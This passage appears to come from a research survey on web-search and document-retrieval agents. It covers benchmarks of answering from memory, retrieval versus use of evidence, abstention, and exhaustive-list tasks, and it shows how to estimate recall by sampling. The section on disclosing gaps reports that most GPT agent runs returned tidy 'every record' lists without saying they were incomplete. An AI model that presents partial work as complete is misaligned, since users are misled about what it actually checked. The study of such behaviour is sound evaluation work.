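A real limit could also produce gains that the estimate leaves out, because the estimate includes only runs that ended with a correct answer. Tongyi-DeepResearch gave no answer in 38% of its runs, mostly because its history exceeded its context window. Some of those runs might have ended correctly if a limit had made it answer earlier.

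The figures are therefore a favourable estimate of how many correct answers the agents would still give under a search limit, not a measurement of their accuracy. The limit would also affect the agents unequally, because it is above GLM 5.1's median of 14 searches but well below gpt-oss-120b's median of 33.

### Right answers from memory

The gap between accuracy and the rate of complete searches in GSM-Agent does not show how many right answers came from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests this more directly, with models released up to the spring of 2026.

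Models first answered BrowseComp questions without tools. A question counted as answered if any of four attempts was right, which gives a higher figure than a single attempt would. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions this way, and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 20.4%. Search tools raised MiniMax's score by 28.5 points to about 73% and DeepSeek's by 49.4 points to about 70%.

The next test used BrowseComp-Plus, whose fixed collection lets experimenters remove documents. They deleted every gold document from the index and left the irrelevant and misleading ones. Six models could search as usual, but the remaining documents were not supposed to support the right answer. On average, the models answered 6.2% of questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, compared with 26.1% without search. MiniMax answered only 8.0% correctly, and Kimi K2.6 answered 2.3%, compared with 25.5% without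 search.

*LiveBrowseComp* interprets the fall as a sign that agents use search to confirm their guesses and go wrong when they don't find confirmation. But the instructions also changed between the two conditions. Without tools, the prompt told models to commit to their best answer and guess when uncertain. With tools, the default prompt asked for rigorous research from several sources and told models to answer once they had enough information. An agent that followed this second prompt and reported that it had found no support would count as wrong. The 20-point fall therefore includes both cases where misleading documents drew an agent away from a right answer and cases where an agent properly declined to guess.

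Other evidence suggests that models declining to guess could explain part of the fall. In an experiment without search tools, *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* gave models passages on the right topic that didn't contain the answer. Gemma 4 abstained in 57.8% of responses with these passages and 8.5% without passages. Qwen3.5 abstained in 41.8% with them and 2.0% without, while Nemotron hardly ever abstained in either case. The comparison is rough because the conditions without passages always included a suggested wrong answer, while some of the conditions with passages didn't.

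*LiveBrowseComp* also traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model examined, the information in more than half of the queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than from a search result. This can be reasonable, since an agent that guesses "Idaho" and then looks up Idaho's capital is testing a hypothesis. More worryingly, after agents retrieved a supporting document, they used its evidence within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time.

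To limit how much models can answer from memory, *LiveBrowseComp* uses 335 questions that each depend on an obscure fact from the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The facts come from sources such as film databases, sports results and earthquake records. Without tools, all the models tested scored below 2%.

With tools, eleven models averaged between 28.0% (MiniMax M2.5) and 43.2% (GPT-5.4) over four attempts. The same models scored between 51.4% and 77.3% on BrowseComp. The abstract gives the drop as 25 to 40 points, but the published scores show drops of 14 to 36 points. DeepSeek V3.2 had the smallest drop and moved from last place on BrowseComp to sixth.

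People solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones, so the new questions are probably not harder in themselves. Much of the drop plausibly occurred because the agents got less help from memory. Part of it could also come from their search service, which may cover recent, obscure pages poorly.

Any fixed set of recent questions will become less useful as new models learn the facts. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) addresses this with 400 English and 400 Chinese questions that a group of agents writes from new web content, so that new questions can easily replace old ones.

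### Evidence that agents retrieve but don't use

Liu and colleagues compared six agents and found that they often failed even after retrieving an answer document. For five of the agents, between 52% and 64% of failures were retrieval gaps, in which the agent had retrieved no answer document. For the sixth, Kimi K2.6, 52% of failures were utilization gaps, in which it had retrieved at least one. DeepSeek V4 Pro had almost the same accuracy as Kimi K2.6, but more of its failures were retrieval gaps.

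Retrieval gaps make up 48% of Kimi's failures, but 24% when runs without an answer are excluded. About three-quarters of Kimi's wrong answers therefore came after it had retrieved at least one answer document.

Liu and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o could answer when given the marked documents directly, with no search. It answered 87.5% of questions correctly from all the gold documents and 87.4% from the answer documents alone, so the documents supporting the other clues added almost nothing. However, GPT-4o was given only relevant documents, whereas a searching agent may need those supporting documents to identify the answer.

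The six agents averaged 59.5%, 28 points below the test's 87.5%. The gap reflects both poor searching and a change of reader, because the test also replaced each agent with GPT-4o as the reader. A newer model might score above 87.5%.

Some answers marked wrong may be correct but in an unexpected form. Liu and colleagues found that 19.9% of Kimi's wrong answers closely resembled the reference answer as text, and suggested that cleaning up the format would recover roughly that share. That estimate is probably too high, because their similarity measure also counts some incorrect answers as close matches. For example, it scores "1987" against "1988" at 0.75, above the threshold of 0.6.

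*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, from November 2026, intervened at different points between the search and the answer. It tested Qwen3.5-35B on 25 BrowseComp-Plus questions and Nemotron 3 Nano, a 30-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, on 26. Each model had previously answered its questions wrongly from memory. The agents received each question with and without that wrong answer as a hint, and had up to 20 rounds of tool calls.

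One intervention put a page containing the answer at the top of the first search results. The agent saw its title and a preview of 500 characters but had to open the page to read the rest. The table gives the share of runs without and with this hint.

| Model and condition | Answer page appeared in results | Agent opened a decisive source |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, ordinary search | 42% / 31% | 19% / 8% |
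| Nemotron, page placed first | 100% / 100% | 38% / 46% |
| Qwen3.5, ordinary search | 44% / 44% | 24% / 32% |
| Qwen3.5, page placed first | 100% / 100% | 40% / 36% |

The agents opened a decisive source in fewer than half of the runs, even with the page at the top of the list. Accuracy rose by 22 points for Qwen3.5 (95% interval 6 to 38) and by 10 points for Nemotron (−4 to 25).

Another intervention put a decisive passage, an excerpt that settles the question, into the agent's instructions at the start, so the agent didn't have to find or open anything. Compared with a control condition that used a neutral passage, this raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 (35 to 66) and 22.4 points for Nemotron (8 to 40).

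With the decisive passage available before the first query, Qwen3.5 answered correctly in 44 of 50 runs and Nemotron in only 21 of 52. In 19 of the 51 Nemotron runs that finished without a technical fault, the model searched until it reached the 20-round limit, then returned no text even when asked for a final answer with no tools available. Since it already had the passage, it was over-searching from its first query.

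Nemotron could usually answer correctly from the passages. With search tools, 21 of the 26 answers it gave in the required format were right. In a separate test without search tools, it answered the same questions from the same passages correctly in 93 of 104 attempts. The search tools may not account for the whole difference between the two tests, because the position of the passage and the way the prompt asked for an answer also differed. Strict marking explains a little of the difference, because accepting answers in bold type would have added four correct runs.

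A wrong answer earlier in the conversation can also keep a model from answering correctly, even when it has passages that contain the answer. In the larger experiment without tools, Nemotron answered 73.2% of questions correctly from such passages. Its accuracy fell by 16.1 points when the conversation also included its own earlier wrong answer, stated confidently. When a user insisted on a wrong answer, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell by 12.6 points, more often because it abstained than because it agreed with the user.

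### Failing to find, failing to use and failing to abstain

An agent without enough evidence can still behave well by saying that it doesn't know. *Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WebDetective, a benchmark with 200 questions and a controlled copy of Wikipedia. It scores whether an agent admits that it lacks enough evidence separately from finding evidence and using it.

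The questions contain no hint of the route to the answer. In one, the agent must name the father of the Australian footballer Kane Cornes. The direct link is missing, so the agent has to go from Kane to his brother Chad, from Chad to their stepmother Nicole, and from Nicole to her husband, Graham. The agent can see each name only after visiting the page before it, so it cannot take a shortcut through other pages.

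Song and colleagues count a run as having sufficient knowledge if the agent visited every page in the chain, if it could supply the missing facts from memory, or if a judge could answer the question from the pages the agent visited. To test memory, they asked the model for each missing fact separately, for example "Kane Cornes has brother ___".

Of the 25 models from 2025 tested, GPT-5 and Grok-4 both answered 50.5% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 had sufficient knowledge for 79% of the questions and Grok-4 for 74%. They differed much more in when they refused to answer.

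The published scores are precise enough to recover the underlying counts. Let *n* be the number of refusals, *y* the number of refusals with insufficient knowledge and *x* the number of right answers with sufficient knowledge. GPT-5 had sufficient knowledge on 158 of the 200 questions and lacked it on 42. Its scores for refusing appropriately and for using its knowledge are then

2*y* / (*n* + 42) = 0.0889

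2*x* / (158 + 200 − *n*) = 0.4958

The only whole numbers that fit are *n* = 3, *y* = 2 and *x* = 88. The same method works for Grok-4.

| Model and knowledge | Right | Wrong | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, sufficient | 88 | 69 | 1 | 158 |
| GPT-5, insufficient | 13 | 27 | 2 | 42 |
| Grok-4, sufficient | 84 | 34 | 30 | 148 |
| Grok-4, insufficient | 17 | 16 | 19 | 52 |

GPT-5 failed to find sufficient knowledge for the 42 questions in the second row. It failed to use its knowledge on the 70 questions in the first row that it got wrong or refused. It also failed to abstain on the 40 questions it answered with insufficient knowledge, though 13 of those answers were right. Grok-4 had the same accuracy but gave 50 wrong answers, compared with GPT-5's 96, because it refused more often. However, 30 of its 49 refusals came when it had sufficient knowledge.

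The 40 answers that GPT-5 gave with insufficient knowledge are the closest equivalent to premature answers. A count based only on retrieved documents could be higher, because WebDetective also accepts facts from the model's memory.

The memory test probably overcounts failures to use knowledge. A model may correctly name Kane's brother when asked, yet never identify him as relevant during a search. Working out which facts matter is the hard part of these questions, so some of the 70 failures are failures to search for the right facts.

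Agents also earn credit for refusing to answer even when they gave up too soon. *Demystifying deep search* (2025), the preprint of the same paper, describes agents that declared an answer unavailable after a few failed searches. In one case, the agent had found that Chad was Kane's brother but would not visit Chad's page. Refusing to answer in such a case counts as appropriate because the agent didn't know enough, although the next step was obvious. The preprint also gives a margin of error of about seven points for accuracy near 50%, so small differences between models mean little.

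More recent models still have trouble refusing. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) tested ten models on multi-step questions that call for a refusal, for example because they rest on a false premise or leave out a necessary detail. When the models could search, the best one refused correctly only 42.9% of the time. Access to search turned correct refusals into answers more often than it produced new correct refusals.

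### Which comparisons show cause and effect

The correlation of 0.99 between recall and accuracy is across different models, and a more capable model may both write better queries and reason better about the results. SeekBench's finding that agents were right more often when they had good evidence has a similar weakness, since evidence may be easier to find for easier questions.

Liu and colleagues removed the effect of question difficulty by comparing agents on the same question. On 366 questions where only some agents retrieved an answer document, the agents that retrieved one were right 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. Differences in recall also accounted for 56% to 60% of each stronger agent's advantage over gpt-oss-120b. This is much better evidence than a comparison of averages, but it still compares different agents with different knowledge.

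An agent's prior knowledge could produce the same pattern. An agent that suspects the right answer can search for it by name, which makes it more likely to retrieve an answer document and answer correctly. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* shows this effect by giving agents the right answer as a hint. Qwen3.5's recall of answer documents rose by 7.5 points and its accuracy by 17 points, while Nemotron's recall rose by 10.6 points and its accuracy by 21. The 2.2% figure therefore doesn't mean that memory is unimportant, because an agent that remembers an answer will often retrieve a document containing it.

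To show that better retrieval causes better answers, an experiment has to change what the agent retrieves. The same study did this by returning 20 results per search instead of five, in runs that included a wrong hint. Recall of answer documents rose by 8.6 points (3.4 to 14.0), but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points (−5.0 to 6.0). The agents opened answer documents no more often than they did with five results.

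That result suggests the correlation across agents overstates the benefit of retrieving more. In the table of six agents, each extra point of answer-document recall goes with about 1.3 points of accuracy. At that rate, an 8.6-point gain in recall should have added about 11 points of accuracy, well above the top of the interval. But the gain in recall is uncertain, and the experiment used different agents and a different search tool, so it doesn't rule out a benefit for stronger models.

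In GSM-Agent, forcing agents to continue changed how they searched and made their searches more complete, but it didn't consistently improve accuracy. It also lengthened the history and made agents reconsider their answers, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the extra documents.

The strongest causal evidence comes from replacing a neutral passage with a decisive one while keeping the question, the agent and the passage's position the same. The gains of 51.0 and 22.4 points can therefore be attributed to the passage's content. They were measured on two fairly small models with their thinking mode switched off, using about 25 questions that each model had previously answered wrongly. The agent also had the right passage in view from the start, which is a much greater advantage than having its page somewhere in a list of results.

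## Tasks where every relevant document must be found

When a task is to list every document that meets a condition, missing even one makes the answer incomplete. An agent asked for a single fact, such as the name of a bridge, can miss a document and still be right. Exhaustive searches are common in law and medicine. A paralegal may need every court opinion that cites a certain case, and a doctor may need every published report of a drug causing kidney injury.

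### Scoring a list

Three measures describe how good a list is. Precision is the share of the listed documents that are relevant. Recall is the share of all the relevant documents that are on the list. Unlike evidence recall, it ignores documents that the agent retrieved but left off the list. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose Ellerby's archive holds 500 inspection reports, 20 of which mention rust, and someone asks for all of those 20.

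| List | Reports listed | Relevant reports listed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but incomplete | 12 | 12 | 100% | 60% | 75% |
| Longer, with some errors | 25 | 18 | 72% | 90% | 80% |
| The whole archive | 500 | 20 | 4% | 100% | 8% |

Every report on the list of 12 mentions rust, but checking the list would not reveal that eight more such reports exist. The list of 25 contains seven obvious mistakes but would be much more useful to an engineer looking for rust. The search-complete rate is too coarse to distinguish the two lists.

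### Lists compiled from the open web

Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSearchQA*, wrote 900 questions for agents that search the live web. Some have a single answer, and others ask for a complete list, such as all countries that meet three conditions on population, life expectancy and vaccination. A language model matches the agent's items to the reference list, and each response falls into one of four groups:

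- **Fully correct:** the list has every right item and nothing else.
- **Partially correct:** it has some of the right items but not all, and possibly some wrong ones.
- **Correct with extra answers:** it has every right item and at least one wrong one.
- **Fully incorrect:** it has no right items.

Separating partial answers from padded ones is useful because they need opposite fixes. An agent that leaves items out may need to search for longer. An agent that answers "New Hampshire and Vermont" when asked which US states border Maine needs to drop Vermont, which does not border it.

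In the results published in January 2026, Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent was fully correct on 66.1% of questions, with an average F1 of 81.9%. It gave extra answers on 10.3% and was fully incorrect on 10.0%, which leaves 13.7% partially correct. GPT-5 Pro was fully correct on 65.2%, with an F1 of 79.0%. An undated leaderboard, LLM Stats' *DeepSearchQA*, ranks Claude Opus 4.8 first of six models, with a score of 0.931. If that score is F1, the benchmark's main ranking measure, it is 11 points above the best result in January.

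DeepSearchQA scores only the final list, so if an item is missing, the agent may never have found it or may have found it and wrongly discarded it. Individual runs sometimes show which happened. On a question about airport punctuality, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that supposedly held all the data, couldn't open it, and stopped. The Gemini agent also came across the data but went on to other sources, and its answer was partially correct.

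### Ten collections with every document labelled

In *MExAS*, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) tested newer agents on much longer lists. They built ten closed collections, of 4,676 to 290,956 documents each, from existing datasets in which people or official records had already labelled each document. They kept relevant documents rare, at 3.7% to 8.4% of a collection.

The three agents were GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra, both running in OpenAI's agent program Codex, and Claude Opus 5.5, in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each agent got a folder of files, a question and a command line, with no internet access. It could open files, search them and write programs to process them, so it wasn't limited to the top few results of a search tool. For each task, Zhang and colleagues drew ten random halves of the collection and ran each agent once on each half, for a total of 100 runs per agent.

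| Agent | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 on 100 documents | Tokens used, relative to the collection | Cost of ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 64.9% | 62.8% | 56.4% | 92.9% | 0.06× | $36 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 65.0% | 69.6% | 61.0% | 92.9% | 0.08× | $173 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.9% | 81.9% | 64.4% | 94.0% | 2.56× | $317 |
| Baseline that reads everything | 43.5% | 80.8% | 54.5% | – | 1.61× | $29 |

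The F1 scores are averages over the tasks, so they are lower than the formula gives for the average precision and recall.

For the "F1 on 100 documents" column, the agents classified 100 documents per task, half of them relevant, with almost no searching. F1 differed by about 30 points between these small sets and the large ones, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that finding relevant documents is much harder than recognising them. The gap is weak evidence for this, because relevant documents made up half of the small sets but only about 5% of the large ones.

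On the small sets, Opus 5.5 had a precision of 94.8% and a recall of 93.4%, so it wrongly accepted about 5% of the irrelevant documents. If it judged 1,000 documents equally well and only 50 were relevant, it would list roughly 47 relevant documents and 49 irrelevant ones. Its F1 would be about 64%, almost exactly what it scored on the large collections.

Recall allows a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the number of irrelevant documents. All three agents had a recall of about 93% on the small sets. On the large collections, recall fell by 30 percentage points for GPT-6.1-Sol, 23 for GPT-6-Astra and 12 for Opus 5.5.

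The averages also hide large differences between tasks.

| Collection | Documents | What to find | Recall: GPT-6.1-Sol | GPT-6-Astra | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 290,956 | Statements that their passage contradicts | 20% | 26% | 75% |
| CLERC | 60,139 | Passages that cite one of four court cases, with the citation hidden | 52% | 74% | 77% |
| CaseHOLD | 50,579 | Court decisions with the wrong summary of a cited case | 24% | 34% | 34% |
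| FEVEROUS | 50,505 | Claims that their evidence refutes | 55% | 60% | 86% |
| CUAD | 8,306 | Contract clauses of a given type | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Evidence Inference | 8,162 | Trials in which a treatment lowered an outcome | 78% | 86% | 97% |
| HoVer | 7,248 | Claims that their articles don't support | 73% | 75% | 88% |
| BioDEX | 7,108 | Papers reporting a given drug reaction | 75% | 76% | 78% |
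| Codeforces + CodeNet | 6,109 | Programs that an online judge rejected | 65% | 78% | 96% |
| MedQA+ | 4,676 | Clinical notes with a medical error | 96% | 96% | 97% |

All the agents did well on CUAD and MedQA+, whose full text is short enough to fit roughly within a model's context window.

The labels also contain errors. Zhang and colleagues sampled 1,000 documents that the agents had listed but the answer key counted as wrong, and another model, GPT-6.2-Sol, judged 58.5% of them to be relevant. Precision is therefore probably much higher than the table suggests. The problem is most extreme in HoVer, where the listed documents counted as wrong made up 12% of the collection, and GPT-6.2-Sol judged 95% of those it checked to be relevant. If its judgments are right, the HoVer key omits more than twice as many relevant documents as it contains, and recall on that task is measured against only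 a minority of the relevant documents. However, GPT-6.2-Sol belongs to the same model family as two of the agents and may share their mistakes.

### Collection size and cost

To see how collection size affects recall, Zhang and colleagues ran the agents three times on nested subsets of each collection. As the subsets grew from a tenth of the collection to all of it, average recall fell from 80.0% to 48.4% for GPT-6.1-Sol, from 84.3% to 53.1% for GPT-6-Astra, and only from 84.2% to 81.2% for Opus 5.5. Precision hardly changed. Errors in the answer key can't easily explain the drops in recall, since the key stayed the same as the collections grew.

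Token use may explain this. The two GPT agents used 6% and 8% as many tokens as the collections contained, not counting text they reread from a cache, so they can't have read more than a small part. Opus 5.5 used more than two and a half times as many tokens as the collections contained, ranging from half the length of the Evidence Inference collection to 25 times the length of MedQA+. Rejected programs accounted for $111 of its $317 cost.

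In the baseline, GPT-6-Luna, a cheaper and weaker model, reads every document in batches of up to 20 and marks the relevant ones. Its recall was only one point below Opus 5.5's, at less than a tenth of the cost, but it had the lowest F1 of the four because it accepted many irrelevant documents. Zhang and colleagues suggest having a stronger model check its list. At the baseline's average precision and recall, that list would hold about 9% of the collection, so checking it would be fairly cheap, but wouldn't recover relevant documents the baseline had missed.

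A system that reads every document can still return an incomplete list. One such system had a recall of 80.8%, which means the model rejected about a fifth of the relevant documents after reading them.

### Filtering with rules and reading with sub-agents

The GPT agents mostly wrote programs to pick out the relevant documents. In one run on the full NLI collection, GPT-6.1-Sol printed 295 documents and wrote rules to detect signs of contradiction, such as negations and conflicting numbers or dates. It applied the rules to all 290,956 documents, looked at samples of the matches, and revised the rules over several rounds. Its final list of 3,260 documents included 2,057 of the 11,638 it should have found.

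Zhang and colleagues measured how much of each document had reached the model by checking whether five-word sequences found only in that document appeared in the output of the agent's tools. In the NLI run, no such sequence appeared for 98.9% of the documents, including 1,523 of the 2,057 correct ones. Rules can evidently find documents that the model never reads. But on NLI, CLERC and CaseHOLD, 84% to 98% of the documents that the GPT agents missed had also never reached the model.

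When at least half of a relevant document's distinctive sequences had appeared, the agent listed it 91% of the time. The agent had chosen which documents to look at, often because they already seemed to match, so recall might not reach 91% even if it read everything.

Some conditions are hard to express as rules. To find rejected programs, GPT-6.1-Sol ran each program on the sample inputs printed with the problem. Of the 305 rejected programs, 221 pass all the sample tests and fail only on the judge's hidden tests, and the agent missed 197 of those. On FEVEROUS, GPT-6-Astra compared the words of each claim with the words of its evidence. One false claim swapped two reviewers' ratings, but both numbers were in the evidence, so the rule discarded the claim as supported.

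In 99 of its 100 runs, Opus 5.5 instead handed batches of documents to sub-agents, which are separate model instances that work on part of a task and report back. The median run used 56.5 sub-agents. To save money, Zhang and colleagues limited the sub-agents to a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. On the full NLI collection, Opus 5.5 made 179 batches and reached a recall of 79.7%, compared with 17.7% for the rules that GPT-6.1-Sol wrote.

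With this approach, the main agent has to combine judgments on documents that it hasn't read. Across all the runs, the sub-agents saw most of the text of 79% of the documents, while Opus 5.5, the main agent, saw most of the text of 1%. In the NLI run, the sub-agents marked 5,161 documents as uncertain. Opus 5.5 inspected 30 of them and then listed all 5,161, which raised recall but left precision at 54.9%. On MedQA+, it told the sub-agents to expect errors in about half of the clinical notes, but 3.8% had them. About half of the notes it listed had no error according to the answer key.

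Models can miss relevant documents even when they read them, as happened on CaseHOLD. The sub-agents saw most of the text of 81% of the documents, but recall was only 34%. GPT-6-Luna reached 56% recall by reading everything, and Opus 5.5 found 80% of the relevant documents in the 100-document test. Much of the loss therefore probably came from the small model's judgments.

Opus 5.5 also resorted to rules when documents were long. On BioDEX, it screened the papers by keyword and sent only excerpts to the sub-agents, which rated how likely each paper was to qualify. In one run, 196 of the 232 papers it missed had passed the screen but were rated below the cutoff it had chosen.

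It isn't clear how much these habits come from the models and how much from the software they ran in. Claude Code has built-in support for sub-agents, and Zhang and colleagues didn't run the GPT models in Claude Code or Opus 5.5 in Codex.

### Choosing the next document to read

Research on high-recall retrieval, much of it motivated by legal review, offers options between writing rules and reading everything. In one of them, continuous active learning, a person judges some documents, and a simple classifier learns from those judgments and reranks the whole collection. The person then judges the documents now at the top, and the cycle repeats. A language model can make the judgments instead of a person.

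Huo, Parry and colleagues (2026), in *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search*, describe such methods with two actions. The system keeps a set of ranked lists and remembers how far down each one it has read. "Select" reads the next unseen document on an existing list. "Spawn" creates a new list, for example by writing a new query, and reads its top document. Each action therefore costs one judgment. If *r*ₜ is 1 when the document read at step *t* is relevant and 0 otherwise, the aim with a budget of *J* judgments is to maximise

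*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_J

A search policy is a rule for choosing between the two actions. The simplest policy spawns one list and reads down it. A policy called move-to-front works through several lists in turn, staying with each for as long as it yields relevant documents. Continuous active learning spawns a new list whenever the classifier has been trained on more judgments.

Huo and colleagues compared four policies on questions from TREC Deep Learning 2019, a standard test collection. GPT-5 wrote the queries and GPT-4o-mini was the judge. They set each question's budget equal to its number of known relevant documents, so only a perfect search could find them all. The best combination used a batch of different queries written at the start, SPLADE (a search tool that learns which words matter), and move-to-front to move between the queries' results. It clearly beat every policy that relied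 only on BM25, an older method that ranks documents by shared words.

They also tried a budget that doesn't depend on knowing the answer, ending each run after 20, 30 or 50 irrelevant documents in a row. Move-to-front again had the highest recall with every search tool, but it also judged more documents, because a relevant document on any list restarts the count. Recall here is relative to the relevant documents that at least one policy found, so it ignores any that all of them missed. The models are older than those in MExAS, and the two studies used different collections, so their recall figures can't be compared directly.

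### Whether agents disclose gaps

A user can still act sensibly on an incomplete list if the agent says the list is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues read the final message of all 300 runs on the half collections.

| Agent | Says the list may be incomplete | Mentions only a limit of the method | Says neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 6 | 0 | 94 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72 | 27 | 1 |

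Of the 200 GPT runs, 184 gave no hint that documents might be missing. Some of the other 16 were very clear about it, including one that called its list a best-effort result and reported that it had individually reviewed only 6,150 of 145,478 records.

Agents did not disclose gaps more often when more documents were missing. Of those 16 runs, 14 were on NLI, two were on FEVEROUS, and none was on CaseHOLD, where the GPT agents found between a quarter and a third of the relevant documents on average. Opus 5.5 had the highest recall and gave by far the most warnings.

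The instructions asked only for an answer file and didn't mention coverage, so an agent that didn't say how much it had read wasn't making a false claim. But someone who asks for "every record" and gets a long, tidy list will reasonably assume that the agent looked at every record. Asking the agent to report how many documents it read is an easy precaution, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether agents would report it accurately.

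### Whether agents can estimate completeness

A warning that a search may be incomplete is more useful if it estimates how complete the search is. *SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can give such an estimate, using 120 Wikipedia articles and 80 survey papers on machine learning. The agent gets an article's opening summary and writes queries to retrieve the remaining passages. Completeness is the share of those passages it finds. The best agents found 42.5% of the passages from Wikipedia and 29.2% from the surveys.

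Part of the difficulty was locating the gaps. Qwen3-235B found 41.0% of the Wikipedia passages when given the ones it had already retrieved, and 57.6% when the experimenters also gave it the article's structure with each missing passage marked.

To test estimation, Kim and colleagues prepared partly complete sets of passages and asked six models what share of the article each set contained. All the models judged the same sets, so their search skill didn't affect the results. Four of the six did worse than a constant guess equal to the average completeness. Every model overestimated the completeness of sets that contained almost nothing. Gemini 2.0 Flash often called such sets nearly complete, while GPT-4o-mini rarely called any set nearly complete, even when it was.

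Kim and colleagues then used conformal prediction, a method that turns rough guesses into ranges with a known reliability. It compares a model's estimates with the truth on a set of practice cases and finds a margin *q* large enough to cover the error in about 90% of them. For a new case with estimate *c*, the range is

*c* − *q* to *c* + *q*

If the new cases resemble the practice cases, the range contains the true value at least 90% of the time. The best estimator, GPT-oss-120b, needed a margin of 38 percentage points on Wikipedia, and Gemini 2.0 Flash needed 74. These margins are too wide to certify a complete search, because when GPT-oss-120b estimates that a set is 100% complete, its range still extends down to 62%.

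The models in this test are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so stronger ones may estimate better. The task is also partly guesswork, since an agent can't determine how much detail a Wikipedia article's editors chose to include.

### Estimating recall by sampling

Lawyers reviewing documents for a court case can estimate recall without a gold list. They read a random sample of the documents that the search left out and count how many are relevant. This lets them estimate the elusion rate, which is the share of left-out documents that are relevant. The method doesn't rely on the searcher's impression of how thorough the search was.

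Let *F* be the number of relevant documents on the list, *N* the number of documents not on it, *n* the size of the sample and *x* the number of relevant documents in the sample. Then

estimated number missed = *N* × *x* / *n*

estimated recall = *F* / (*F* + estimated number missed)

The NLI run by GPT-6.1-Sol makes a good example because the true answer is known. Its list had 3,260 documents, of which 2,057 were relevant, and it left out 287,696. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,500 of those, chosen at random, and finds 50 relevant ones, which is the number to expect on average. The estimates are

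287,696 × 50 / 1,500 ≈ 9,590 documents missed

2,057 / (2,057 + 9,590) ≈ 17.7%

The true recall was also 17.7%. A real sample would contain somewhat more or fewer than 50 relevant documents by chance. The 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 14% to 23%, which is narrow enough to show that the list is badly incomplete. The documents in this collection are short, so the sample is about 80,000 tokens, or half a percent of the collection. The reviewer also needs to estimate *F*, which requires a similar sample from the list itself.

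Sampling works much less well when relevant documents are rare. If a collection of 100,000 documents has only 50 relevant ones and an agent has found 40 of them, its recall is 80%, and ten relevant documents remain among the other 99,960. A random sample of 1,500 from those has an 86% chance of containing none of the ten, in which case the estimated recall would be 100%.

A sample with no relevant documents doesn't prove that none remain. By a standard rule of thumb, if a sample of *n* documents contains no relevant ones, their share of the whole collection is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Here that limit is 0.2%, or 200 documents, so recall could be anywhere between 40/240 = 17% and 100%. To rule out more than ten missing documents at the same confidence, the reviewer would have to read about 24,000, nearly a quarter of the collection, and find no relevant ones. If a cheap model does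 the reading, it may be simpler to read everything.

The reader's mistakes also distort the estimate more when relevant documents are rare. If the reader wrongly marks 1% of irrelevant documents as relevant, a sample of 1,500 will produce about 15 false positives. In the collection with ten missing documents, the reviewer would conclude that about 1,000 were missing. A second, more careful reading of the documents marked relevant removes most of these errors with little extra work.

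The sample has to be random, so it can't be drawn with a search tool, which returns the documents that best match a query. When Opus 5.5 inspected 30 of the documents it was uncertain about, it learned nothing about the ones its sub-agents had rejected. A random sample is also useful before a search. Checking 200 random notes from MedQA+ would have turned up about eight with errors, enough to show that the instruction to expect errors in half the notes was wrong.

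A reviewer might draw a new sample after each extra round of searching and stop at the first sample with no relevant documents. Sometimes that sample will have missed the remaining relevant documents by chance, so the final estimate should come from a fresh sample. This method can't be used on the open web, because nobody has a list of every page to sample from.

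## Why agents answer before the evidence is complete

An agent may answer early because it treats a guess at a missing fact as established, or because a document seems to settle the question. Its training may also have favoured short searches.

Researchers have experimentally tested some possible causes: the order and timing of evidence, misleading documents, and training rewards. The evidence that agents misjudge what they know, or get stuck on one part of a question, comes mostly from analyses of finished runs. Many of the experiments measure the final answer or the number of searches rather than whether the agent stopped with evidence missing, so their link to premature answering is often indirect.

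### Misjudging what the model already knows

In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often two agents, R1-Searcher and Search-R1, searched for facts they already knew, and how often they relied on memory when they should have searched. They tested the agents, both based on Qwen2.5-7B, on four sets of multi-fact questions and used another model, QwQ-32B, to split each run into steps.

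One test for over-searching stops the agent's run just before a search query and has the agent answer the query without searching. If that answer matches the one the agent gave after searching, the test counts the search as unnecessary. By this measure, 20.2% of R1-Searcher's searches and 27.7% of Search-R1's were unnecessary. Because the test compares the two answers with each other and not with the truth, it also counts a search as unnecessary if the agent gave the same wrong answer both times.

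A step without a search counted as under-searching if the agent's answer to the sub-question differed from GPT-4o's. The under-searching rate was 63% for R1-Searcher and 34% for Search-R1. It was over 72% in runs where R1-Searcher made no searches at all.

The under-search rates are shares of steps without a search, not shares of runs that ended with a premature answer. They also include reasoning mistakes. An agent that has all three Ellerby lengths but mistakes feet for metres would count as under-searching, even though another search wouldn't help. GPT-4o can also be wrong.

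Wu and colleagues also compared the number of searches with the number of reasoning steps each question needs. The table covers MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts. Its accuracy figures are derived from the researchers' published shares.

| Searches compared with steps needed | R1-Searcher: share of runs | Accuracy | Search-R1: share of runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
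| Fewer | 21.8% | 13% | 8.8% | 20% |
| Equal | 67.6% | 32% | 40.0% | 31% |
| More | 10.6% | 17% | 51.2% | 17% |

Both agents did worst or nearly worst when they searched too few times, but question difficulty may explain part of this. A four-step question is harder than a two-step one, and it is also easier to search too few times when a question has more steps.

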